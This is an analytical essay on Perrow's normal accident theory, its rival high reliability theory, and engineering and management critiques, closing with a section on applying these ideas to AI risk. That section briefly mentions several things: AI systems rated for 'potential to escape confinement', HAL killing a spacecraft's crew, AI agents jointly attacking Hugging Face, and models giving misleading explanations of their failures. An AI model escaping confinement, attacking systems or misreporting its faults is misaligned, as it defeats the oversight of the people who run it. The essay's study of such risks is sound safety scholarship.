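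Roberts lists two other practices. Managers watch operational decisions without making them, and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. Crews also send safety-critical information through several channels, so a message still arrives if one fails. The carriers used twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice.

### The five hallmarks

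Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, moved the theory's emphasis from structure to attention. They argued that reliable organisations have a "collective mindfulness", meaning that their members notice small details together and are able to act on them. It has five hallmarks:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat every lapse or near miss as a clue to the health of the whole system. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool, which grounded all the aircraft, and he received a commendation for it.
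- Reluctance to simplify: people resist filing an odd event under a familiar heading. NASA managers did the opposite in 2003, when they dismissed the foam that struck the space shuttle Columbia as one more harmless debris strike.
- Sensitivity to operations: people maintain a shared picture of what is happening at this moment, as carrier crews do through their constant talk during landings.
- Commitment to resilience: people prepare to contain surprises that they failed to prevent. In a resilient plant, for instance, a loss of electrical power does not also stop the flow of cooling water.
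- Deference to expertise: decisions go to the person who knows most, as when a deckhand halts flight operations. The 1999 paper called this "underspecification of structures".

The Finnish transport agency's summary of these ideas, Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, describes a chronic worry that ongoing work contains undetected errors, but says people find this worry hard to sustain. APSF (2003), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, describes the US submarine Greeneville, which surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001 and killed nine people. Its sonar operator had not questioned the captain's actions, although his job required it. According to the newsletter, the crew went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". This may be true, but if researchers count a crew as highly reliable until its first accident and as unreliable from then on, no accident can count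 against the theory.

Weick and colleagues went further and claimed that mindfulness reduces the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow feared. People who pay close attention understand more of their system's interactions, and those willing to interrupt a process give themselves slack. Weick had already argued, in a 1990 study of the collision of two airliners at Tenerife, that complexity and coupling rise and fall with the situation. If so, a system's place on Perrow's chart depends partly on the people running it.

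### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The two theories became open rivals in 1993, when Sagan published *The Limits of Safety*. He argued that they contradicted each other on several points:

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | Inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety | Can be the organisation's first priority | Competes with other goals |
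| Redundancy | Makes the system safer | Can cause accidents by adding complexity and encouraging risk |
| Authority | People on the spot can decide | The system needs local and central control at once |
| Training | Constant practice keeps operations safe | Nobody can practise for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from their errors | Fear of blame distorts reports and hinders learning |

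Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or started a war by mistake. He therefore looked for near-accidents and found many, including several during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the klaxon that signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they had reason to think a war had begun. The base contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights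 to stop the aircraft.

Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two. Other radars that could have checked the report were not working.

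Both incidents look like small versions of the accidents Perrow describes. In each, separate small failures combined in a way that no designer had planned, and at Volk Field a security device started the trouble. Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow's view more than the Berkeley group's. A high reliability theorist can reply that no aircraft took off and no commander retaliated, so the incidents show people catching errors, as they did every day on the carriers.

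The absence of a catastrophe cannot show which theory is right. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 in 100 each year from 1945 to 1993, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been about 62 percent. Perrow's theory predicts an accident eventually, and the Berkeley theory predicts very few. Neither specifies a rate, so 48 years without an accidental nuclear war is consistent with both.

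The near-accidents are better evidence, because they show how the safeguards worked. To the base's credit, somebody at Volk Field checked the order before the fighters left, but stopping them then depended on an officer who happened to be able to reach the runway in his car. The case supports the claim that people can interrupt a system accident, but it is poor evidence that the Air Force had organised itself to do so reliably.

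### The exchange of 1994

In a 1994 debate on Sagan's book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, La Porte denied that his group was competing with Perrow and presented its research as a continuation of Perrow's. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *HRO and RE* that, on this view, normal accidents happen for the reasons Perrow gave, but less often than those reasons would lead one to expect, and high reliability research tries to account for the difference.

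Perrow did not accept that the Berkeley theory grew out of his own. He also suspected its researchers of "going native", or becoming too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Sagan called for a political theory of reliability. He thought both sides should give more attention to conflicts of interest within organisations, since people who expect blame have reason to hide errors that others could learn from.

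There is some support for Perrow's suspicion. The 1987 article on carriers appeared in the US Navy's own journal and included thanks to the Navy as a "gracious host" and an argument that carriers needed enough money for time at sea. But it also included the grounding of the Enterprise and an estimate of serious errors across the fleet, which captured observers would have had reason to leave out. Perrow and Sagan's work was open to a different bias. They relied mainly on documents written after something had gone wrong, so they mostly read about failures that had combined, while an observer on a flight deck mostly sees failures that somebody caught.

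Haavik and colleagues describe the debate as ending in deadlock. They also report that the engineer Nancy Leveson suggested the two sides were discussing different kinds of system, since the Berkeley examples were loosely coupled.

### An attempt to reconcile the theories

In 2009, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed in the journal *Human Relations* that the theories seem to conflict only because they describe different points in time. High reliability theory covers the long period in which an organisation keeps small failures from building up, while Perrow's theory covers what happens once those failures have combined and people can no longer follow events. An organisation could therefore fit high reliability theory for years before having an accident that fits Perrow's.

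Perrow rejected this in the same issue. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), the three authors' rejoinder, lists four objections:

1. The misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents.
2. Normal accidents result from the characteristics of a system, and are inevitable whether or not the organisation follows high reliability practices.
3. Complexity and coupling do not depend on when one looks, as his studies of air transport and chemical plants should have made clear.
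4. High reliability theory cannot explain system accidents, so normal accident theory has to stand beside it as a separate theory.

The three authors disputed all four points, and maintained that combining the theories would help people to apply them.

The third objection matters most, because the reconciliation depends on time making a difference. Perrow is right that some kinds of coupling stay the same. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry just as quickly on any day of the year. But other kinds clearly change. Once the emergency feedwater valves were closed, the plant had less to fall back on than it had the week before, with the same design. A carrier with two aircraft in the air has more slack than the same carrier with twenty, which is why crews returning from a refit start with a few aircraft and add more over several weeks.

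Time therefore matters, and organisations can use it to keep slack in a system. This does not reconcile the two sides, because Perrow's second objection is that no practice can reduce the chance of a system accident to zero, and the three authors' account of timing does not address that claim. In practice, the two sides disagree about how low good organisation can bring the chance, and neither theory gives a figure.

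### Few sites, chosen for their success

The Berkeley case studies cannot provide that figure either. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 10 percent chance of a disaster in a given decade. About 90 would avoid one purely by chance. A researcher visiting three of those 90 may find that all three train constantly and reward people for reporting errors. But the organisations that had disasters, which the researcher did not visit, may have done the same. Roberts acknowledges the problem, writing that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning it starts with organisations that researchers already believe are, or should be, reliable.

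Bourrier points out that the group wanted to know how work proceeded at places with good records, not to check which organisations in a large sample qualified. Its choice of sites was reasonable for that purpose. The difficulty arises when other people treat its descriptions as a recipe. The founders made no recommendations, and Rochlin worried that the label "high reliability" implied a fixed standard that organisations could attain. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Hospitals nevertheless took up the idea after a 1999 report on deaths from medical errors. Trading and digital firms have since borrowed from it, and some companies now want the label for their public image.

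The researchers also studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's activities, and the grounding of the Enterprise was a failure of navigation. The study covered PG&E's electricity operations and its nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon, but in 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. Roberts lists the explosion among the cases of organisations that failed to operate reliably. It shows that good practice in one part of a company need not spread to the rest, though it does not refute what her group saw at Diablo Canyon.

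A stronger test would compare similar organisations that differ in their practices and see which have more accidents. Bourrier did part of this when she studied four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. Workers often departed from official procedures at some plants but seldom at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant had organised the work. Her comparison is good evidence that organisation changes what people do, which Perrow would not deny, but she did not measure how much those differences changed the chance of an accident.

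## The view that design and management, not complexity, cause accidents

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers disagreed about how safely people can run a complex, tightly coupled system. System safety engineers ask why anyone would build such a system. They treat accidents as failures to control hazards through design, management and regulation. Some sociologists, including Andrew Hopkins, focus instead on managers, who they think usually had enough warning to prevent the accident.

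### Coupling as a design choice

In 2009, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues set out the main engineering critique in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They agreed with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but objected that he assigned both properties to whole industries when engineers largely choose them for each design. Perrow's own comparison of steam generators supports this, since the design at Three Mile Island gave crews far less time to find a closed valve than other firms' designs did.

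Their main example is air traffic control, which the Berkeley group had studied as a hazardous system that good organisation kept safe. Leveson and colleagues argue that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and limited how controllers pass an aircraft from one sector to the next. They also separated takeoff and landing from the rest of the flight, and reserved different airspace for pilots who fly by sight and pilots who fly by instruments. Most importantly, controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. If two planes are five miles apart on the same route and the one behind is flying 60 miles an hour faster, someone has five minutes to notice before it catches up.

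If this is right, air traffic control is not a counterexample to Perrow's theory. He claimed only that complex, tightly coupled systems will have system accidents, and Dulac and colleagues concede that the safety of loosely coupled systems seems to support him. Perrow later recommended loosening the coupling in systems on purpose. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he favoured building them from separate modules, so that a failure in one would not spread and engineers could test each by itself.

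A defender of Perrow can accept that coupling is a design choice and still argue that the safer choice is often too expensive. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs tend to be less efficient. They note that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years and that its caution was leading towards gridlock. Some coupling also comes from physics. Engineers can give a reactor's crew more time, but they cannot stop the core from producing heat after a shutdown. The critique shows that Perrow was wrong to give a whole industry one position on his chart, but it leaves open whether every system could move to a safer position at a price its owners would pay.

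The two sides also use "coupling" differently. Leveson and colleagues define it as dependence between parts, and say that it creates complexity because each link between two parts is another way for them to interact. Perrow thought that complexity and coupling vary independently, and most of his signs of coupling concern slack. The two can vary independently in that sense, since a university has many links between its departments but also plenty of time to sort out the consequences. Perrow contributed to the confusion, though, by never defining coupling precisely.

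### Risk depends on the hazard

Engineers define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's chart covers only likelihood and never names the event, or hazard, that people are trying to avoid. Bakeries are one of their examples. Perrow regarded the transformation of materials as a feature of dangerous systems, so he had to explain why bakeries, which transform flour into bread, are not dangerous. He argued that the interactions in a bakery are linear. Leveson and colleagues give the simpler explanation that a bakery, however complicated its ovens, has no large store of toxic chemicals or energy to release.

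They conclude that comparisons of risk make sense only between systems with similar hazards, and add that accident rates in several industries do not match their places on the chart. The objection about hazards is a fair criticism of Perrow's chart but less so of his recommendations, because he rated each technology by its potential for catastrophe when he decided which ones to abandon.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

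Leveson and colleagues argue that both Perrow and the Berkeley group confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it will probably meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that always delivers on time but poisons its neighbours is reliable and unsafe. A railway signal that turns red at every small electrical fault is safe, though unreliable because it stops trains unnecessarily. Reactors of the same design as Chernobyl had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures, but this did not guarantee their safety.

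The two goals can conflict. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if it let only its best pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but it would then prepare its crew poorly for war.

A system can have an accident even when every component works. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, although its legs, software and engines all met their specifications. The lander was supposed to slow its descent with engines and shut them off on landing. Investigators attributed the loss to a brief false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. Engineers expected such signals and did not count them as a fault, but the software's designers had been told that a signal from the legs meant the craft had landed. The software therefore shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

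Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of several failures, which seems to exclude this accident. However, he counted design among the things that can fail, and the accident otherwise resembles the ones he described. Nobody had foreseen how the legs and the software would interact, and nobody on Earth could have intervened, because radio signals take minutes to arrive from Mars. The case is a good reason to widen Perrow's definition, but it gives little reason to doubt the rest of his theory.

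### Making systems safer by simplifying them

Perrow argued that safety devices add complexity and so cause new accidents. Leveson and colleagues agree that this is often true of redundancy, but they consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often do better by removing the hazard. If a factory replaces a poisonous solvent with water, for example, it no longer needs gas detectors, alarms or backup ventilation, and the plant becomes simpler. Engineers can also remove opportunities for error by shaping connectors so that each cable fits only the right socket.

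Perrow argues that nobody can foresee every combination of failures, and Dulac and colleagues reply that nobody needs to. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship could sink. However, lifeboats do not prevent the sinking, and the reply works only for systems that have some equivalent. People living near a reactor can evacuate, but that does not protect their town.

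A pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, shows that a company may not take even a simple step to reduce a hazard. Union Carbide, an American company, owned both this plant and the one in Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate gas killed thousands of people in December 1984. According to Perrow (2011), an accident at Institute the following year put some 135 people in hospital, and Union Carbide promised to store only as much of the toxic gas as production required. Keeping the promise needed no new technology, only a regulator willing to enforce it, but the company soon went back to storing huge quantities. In 2008, under a new owner, an explosion at the plant killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the gas.

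### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative to Perrow's theory is STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes. It starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "the power is off whenever this door is open". Each constraint has a controller, which could be an operator, a computer, a manager or a government agency. The controller acts on the system, receives feedback about the result, and relies on a "process model", which is its belief about the system's current state. Accidents happen when this loop of action and feedback fails to enforce a constraint, often because the controller's process model is wrong.

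The accident at Three Mile Island fits this description well:

| Part of the control loop | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| Safety constraint | Water must cover the core |
| Controller | The control room crew |
| Process model | The relief valve is shut and the primary loop has too much water |
| Feedback | A light that showed only the signal to the valve, a misleading water level, and no gauge for the core |
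| Control action | Cutting the flow from the emergency pumps |

The crew's action was sensible if their process model was right. STAMP then applies the same questions to the levels above the crew. For example, Babcock & Wilcox should have told operators after the Davis-Besse accident when to leave the pumps on.

Perrow listed indirect information as a sign of complexity, so he and Leveson agree about much of what went wrong but differ over what to do about it. He treated misleading instruments as a permanent feature of such systems, while an engineer using STAMP would ask for a sensor on the valve, a gauge in the core and a clear rule about the pumps. A defender of Perrow can reply that the missing gauge is obvious only in hindsight, and that before the accident the engineers would have had to know which of the plant's many valves needed better sensors.

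Almost any accident can also easily be described as a failure of control once it has happened, so STAMP's fit with past accidents is weak evidence for it. Better evidence would be fewer accidents among organisations that use it. Leveson and colleagues instead report applying it to real systems, including NASA's management, missile defence and outpatient surgery. In their simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, attempts to speed up development made the design far less safe and shortened development time by less than 2 percent, because people had to redo so much work. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results suggest that safety need not always compete with other goals, but they come from a model rather than finished projects.

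The model also helps explain when the Berkeley group's practices will work elsewhere. A deckhand can halt a landing without knowing what the rest of the ship is doing, because stopping is usually safe on a carrier. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off on a crossing runway. The pilots could not see the whole system, and the remedy was to change the runways or the procedures rather than give pilots more authority.

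Leveson and colleagues also argue that the Berkeley organisations had unusually stable technology and understood it almost completely. The space shuttle was very different. Dulac and colleagues report that it had over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and that NASA had issued more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems that nobody had fully resolved. Shortly before the Columbia disaster, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

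Leveson and colleagues had found only one organisation that put safety first without compromise, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines from flooding. In 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme through hull failure. But keeping water out of a submarine rarely conflicts with its mission, whereas most companies have to trade safety against production every day.

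### Hopkins and the ignored warnings

Hopkins has written several books on industrial accidents. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) discusses his study of the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, which killed two workers and interrupted the state of Victoria's gas supply for two weeks. In 1999, Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, made five objections to Perrow:

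1. The theory applies to only a very small category of accidents.
2. Its concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers.
3. Some crucial parts of it appear to be wrong.
4. Attempts to expand it with ideas about power and interest groups have really replaced it with a different theory.
5. It is of very little use to policymakers.

Perrow would have agreed with the first objection, since he estimated that only a small minority of accidents were system accidents. A theory of rare events can still matter if some of those events are catastrophes. The objection is more serious if even his best example, Three Mile Island, was not a system accident. Hopkins (2001) concludes that it was not in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, arguing that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain the accident.

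There is plenty of evidence for this view, some of it from Perrow himself, who traced what happened to the Babcock & Wilcox memo about Davis-Besse. An engineer named Kelley first raised the alarm, and two colleagues, Dunn and Novack, took up his warning. The memo went to Karrasch, a manager in customer services, and Novack kept calling him for an answer. Months later, another employee met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried away, leaving the employee unsure which problem he meant.

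Meanwhile, Michelson, an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described in a report the danger that operators would see the pressurizer filling up, cut the emergency water and uncover the core. The NRC acknowledged his report but did not pass it on. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

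Investigators found many other lapses. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers. The polishers at Three Mile Island had caused repeated trouble for 18 months. Nobody systematically checked valve positions when shifts changed, and the training department held a two-hour class once a year on what had happened at other plants.

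Perrow replied that warnings like these stand out only in retrospect. The NRC had no good way to analyse the thousands of event reports it was receiving. Karrasch maintained that he had given the memo a low priority because new NRC safety standards were more pressing. Perrow thought everyone at the company had done what their job required. The training department had assured the engineers that operators already knew not to cut back the pumps in a loss-of-coolant accident, but the crew at Three Mile Island did not know they were having one.

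This reply is convincing about the operators but not about the manufacturer. Kelley, Dunn and Novack picked out this warning more than a year before the accident and kept asking about it, so picking it out did not require hindsight. The operators would not have needed a diagnosis if the company had given them a rule to leave the pumps on until temperature and pressure showed that the core was safe. A count of other memos that seemed just as urgent at the time but came to nothing would help Perrow's case. If there were hundreds, Karrasch's decision would look more reasonable.

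The memos also illustrate Hopkins's complaint about definitions. Perrow distinguished system accidents from component failure accidents by whether anyone had anticipated the sequence, but he did not specify who had to anticipate it. Michelson had foreseen the most damaging part of this accident. A defender of Perrow could say that Michelson had not foreseen the closed feedwater valves or the misleading light, and that the crew had to deal with all of these problems at once. But the closed valves did not significantly affect the outcome, so this is a rather weak reason to call the accident unforeseeable.

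Hopkins suspected that Perrow wanted to protect operators from blame, and pointed out that an explanation based on management protects them equally well. He may be right, but Perrow's motive doesn't affect whether his theory is correct. A better answer to Hopkins is that investigators can find bad management almost anywhere if they look for it after an accident. Soon after the Bhopal disaster, US safety inspectors visited the Institute plant and found nothing wrong. Nine months later the plant had an accident, and the inspectors returned and called it "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow tells this story as an example of incompetent regulation, but it also gives reason to doubt explanations that blame management. To show that the lapses at Three Mile Island caused the accident, Hopkins would need to show that plants without accidents had fewer such lapses.

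Other researchers have tried to explain why organisations overlook such warnings. Turner argued in 1978 that disasters have an "incubation period" in which signs of danger build up unnoticed, often because no one person has all of them. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, each safe return of a shuttle with damaged O-rings made the damage seem more acceptable. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He found that each unit had gradually replaced the official procedures with habits that suited its own work, which did no harm until the units suddenly depended on each other. Snook therefore explains the accident by tight coupling as well as drift. Turner also doubted that management could prevent every disaster. *Barry Turner*, an article on his work, quotes him on the limits "upon our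 ability to prevent disaster", and he thought prevention always depended partly on luck.

### Perrow on executives and regulators

In his later writing, Perrow himself attributed most of the best-known disasters to the people in charge. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, he wrote that neither Chernobyl in 1986 nor the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 were normal accidents. TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima, had by then admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evading regulations and training its workers poorly. Perrow also ruled out Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico as normal accidents. He wrote that such an accident was "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it".

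Perrow was less clear about Fukushima a year earlier. The abstract of *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) predicts that normal accidents will inevitably occur in complex, tightly coupled systems and lead to the kind of cascading disaster seen at Fukushima. He may have changed his mind as more evidence came out, or he may have meant only that the damage spread in a similar way.

Perrow took the same view of the 2008 financial crisis. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) argued that the financial sector had become complex and tightly coupled, so that unusually high mortgage defaults grew into a system accident. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), published in the same volume, Perrow agreed that the sector had both properties but blamed "behavior by key agents" who knew what risks they were taking. Complexity, he argued, had made it easier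 for them to deceive people, and coupling had spread the damage. In 2012 he wrote more cautiously that the cause was still under debate but that people had ignored warnings for years.

Perrow's distinction between causing a disaster and aiding it is hard to maintain. Honest bankers might have avoided the crisis altogether, but dishonest ones might have ruined only a few banks if banks had depended less on one another. Dishonesty and interdependence were both causes in the sense that changing either could have prevented the disaster. Perrow mentions a 1999 change in US law that let the same firm combine commercial banking with riskier investment activities. If that change tightened the coupling, as he believed, coupling was partly a result of political choices, which is close to Leveson's view of engineering.

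His 2012 essay also requires that, in a normal accident, "everyone tries very hard to play safe". This excludes the many disasters that careless managers could have caused by themselves, but it leaves very few major accidents for the theory to explain, and Three Mile Island may not be one of them. It is difficult to argue that a manufacturer was trying very hard if it knew of nine stuck valves and told none of its customers. A defender can still argue that the theory was always about the accidents that would remain if everyone behaved well. This position is coherent but hard to support with evidence, because researchers have no large set of perfectly managed nuclear plants to study.

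Regulators also contributed to the problem. Perrow recounts that when the NRC sharply increased its inspections after some near misses, Senator Pete Domenici, who had received large donations from the nuclear industry, threatened to halve the agency's budget. The NRC then cut the inspections back. Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) observes that complexity and tight coupling do not seem central to Perrow's criticism of regulators, whose faults included dependence on powerful politicians and too few inspectors. Any badly run office could have similar faults. This supports Hopkins's fourth objection, because an explanation based on power can account for these failures without normal accident theory.

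Perrow still wanted to abandon nuclear power, but he now had a second argument. Even if good management could prevent most disasters, he did not expect companies and regulators to provide it everywhere and for decades. Hopkins and Leveson could accept his evidence of bad management and still reject his conclusion, because they are more hopeful that organisations can improve. Perrow's second argument depends on a political judgement, and someone could accept it without believing that any accident is unpreventable.

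## The arguments for and against applying the theory to AI

Perrow's critics and defenders mostly argued about reactors, spacecraft and banks. Since 2018, several researchers have argued that AI systems also combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. The replies to these researchers resemble the arguments of Leveson and Hopkins, who thought better design and management could prevent most of the accidents that worried Perrow.

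### Maas on opacity, speed and competition

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, made an early case for applying the theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He warned that people who picture an AI accident as a factory robot hitting a worker, or a chatbot malfunctioning, will underestimate how often networked AI systems fail and how far the damage spreads.

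He began with the opacity of neural networks. Nobody can formally prove how one will behave, or test it in every situation it will meet. Operators may also fail to recognise a near miss, because they don't know what one would look like, so they get little warning before a serious failure. Speed makes this worse, because an AI system that trades shares or defends a computer network may finish acting before the person watching it notices a mistake. The people in charge also have goals other than safety. A developer with a deadline has reason to overlook a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret for fear of revealing how its AI works. Finally, competitors push each other to deploy sooner and react faster, and may deliberately feed each other's systems misleading data.

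Only some of this supports Perrow's theory. Speed is a clear case of tight coupling. Conflicting goals and competition would cause accidents with any technology, and are closer to Perrow's later complaints about executives than to his account of system accidents. Maas also says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker, but that is a problem of diagnosis. A flaw in one model that did three different jobs at a bank would be a better example.

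Maas largely exempted from the theory uses of AI in which slow human institutions stand between the AI's output and any harm. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may be biased, but a court takes time to act on its score, which gives people a chance to notice errors. He also expected fewer problems where everyone involved wants safety, as in healthcare and transport, because they are more willing to share what they learn. Neither condition holds in war or cyberattacks. He feared a "flash war", in which rival systems react to each other and escalate the conflict before anyone can stop them.

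He advised regulators not to rely solely on a person who approves the AI's decisions. Such a person may serve mainly to take the blame after an accident, which the researcher M. C. Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone". Maas suggested several other measures:

- making AI systems less opaque, or less tightly coupled to whatever they control
- limiting their speed or autonomy outside the conditions their designers intended
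- encouraging organisations to share incident reports and good practice
- using a variety of AI models, so that one flaw does not disable them all
- funding research on AI that can explain its decisions

Maas called these suggestions largely speculative, and some of them are expensive. A slower trading program loses money to faster rivals, and a company that runs three different models has to test all three.

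### A scheme for scoring AI systems

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned the theory into a procedure that a company could follow before anything goes wrong:

1. Judge whether people could intervene in time. This depends on how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how well people can see what the system is doing (0 to 5), how often someone checks it, and how easily they could correct or replace it (0 to 5).
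2. List everything the AI controls. For each item, estimate the worst damage that a malicious person could do by taking over the AI.
3. Rate the coupling and complexity around the AI, and look up the risk of a system accident in a table.
4. Rate the energy in the system and the "knowledge gap", which is how far people's use of a technology has outrun their understanding of it. Another table gives the potential damage and indicates whether it could reach operators, other staff and users, bystanders or future generations.

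They adapted their table of system accident risk from Perrow's chart:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderately complex | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The scores then determine what the company should do. If the AI acts quickly and people rarely check it or cannot see what it is doing, the company should add monitoring. If people cannot easily correct the AI or take it offline, the company needs a backup that does not use AI. If the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, the company should simplify the connections around the AI and add central control. The company also needs an ethics committee if there is any significant danger to bystanders or future generations. Williams and Yampolskiy also rate the AI itself from 0 to 3 on qualities such as autonomy and the potential to escape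 confinement. At level 2 and above, they advise security measures that treat the AI as a weak human adversary.

One of their examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It acts within seconds and its owner may not check on it for weeks, but they give it the highest score for correctability because the owner can reset it or clean the floor by hand. They estimate that its movements could do at most $200 of damage, and they rate the risk of a system accident as medium because a small change in a room can send it along a very different path. After they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They acknowledged that this was more harm than they had thought such a robot could do.

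The energy ratings have a more basic fault. They suit chemical plants and trains, but a computer counts as low-energy however much it controls. Another example is HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Williams and Yampolskiy rate both the energy and the knowledge gap of the ship's life support as low, which their table converts into low potential damage, although they also say that HAL could kill every astronaut on board. An AI system that ran a bank's payments could look fairly harmless for the same reason.

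Their advice to add central control is also doubtful. They say themselves that centralisation makes a system less complex but more tightly coupled, so a company that followed the advice might reduce one of Perrow's problems and worsen the other. The questions about intervention are the most useful part of the scheme, because to answer them a company has to work out how much time it would have to react and what it would use instead of the AI.

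### Availability, incompleteness and chains of models

Alan Chan also applied the theory to AI in "Loss of Control: 'Normal Accidents' and AI Systems", a 2021 workshop paper. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, credit him with the point that a model may do harm when it is given data unlike its training data. Drawing partly on Chan and Maas, they proposed judging AI systems by their availability and incompleteness as well as their complexity and coupling.

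Availability is how easily people can obtain a technology. Few organisations can build a reactor, but many people can download a language model and build a product on it. An accident could therefore happen almost anywhere, including in organisations with no experience of running dangerous systems. Incompleteness means that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether we would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time.

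Both properties are reasons to expect more accidents, but not necessarily more system accidents. Suppose three models work in sequence, each is right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent and none corrects another. The chain will be right only about 51 percent of the time. Anyone could have calculated this beforehand, so Perrow would class the failures as component failures.

The same is probably true of one of their real examples, in which an automated system in India denied food rations to an applicant, who later starved. One bad decision seems to have been enough, without any surprising interaction. The case also suggests a limit to Maas's exemption for slow institutions, because extra time helps only if somebody uses it to review the decision.

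In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues thought that AI models were not yet tightly coupled because "few systems pipe models together", meaning that few fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and it has begun to. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe developers who leave safety to "guard models" and filters around the main model. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These examples don't show how common such chains have become. A chain of models is also not tightly coupled if someone has enough time to catch an error between steps.

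Bianchi and colleagues would put such a pause into the chain. If a carmaker connected a language model to a self-driving car's brakes and steering, they would require the user to confirm each operation on a screen. This would loosen the coupling, but confirmation suits a change of destination better than an emergency stop.

### Whether an opaque model makes a system complex

Maas treats the opacity of AI models as evidence of complexity in Perrow's sense. So do Bianchi and colleagues, who point to GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). But Perrow's claim was about unplanned interactions between parts, not the number of parts. In a hospital that uses an AI model, the model is one part, whatever goes on inside it.

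Opacity is neither necessary nor sufficient for interactive complexity. Suppose the hospital reads X-rays with a model that nobody understands, and a radiologist examines every image before seeing the model's answer. That answer goes to only one person, who is well placed to notice a mistake. Interactions can also surprise people when every part is easy to understand, as the false signal from the Mars Polar Lander's legs did.

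It does support Perrow's claim in a more limited way, because it makes interactions harder to diagnose and foresee. Perrow included limited understanding and indirect information among his signs of complexity. An AI that explains itself may not solve the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation.

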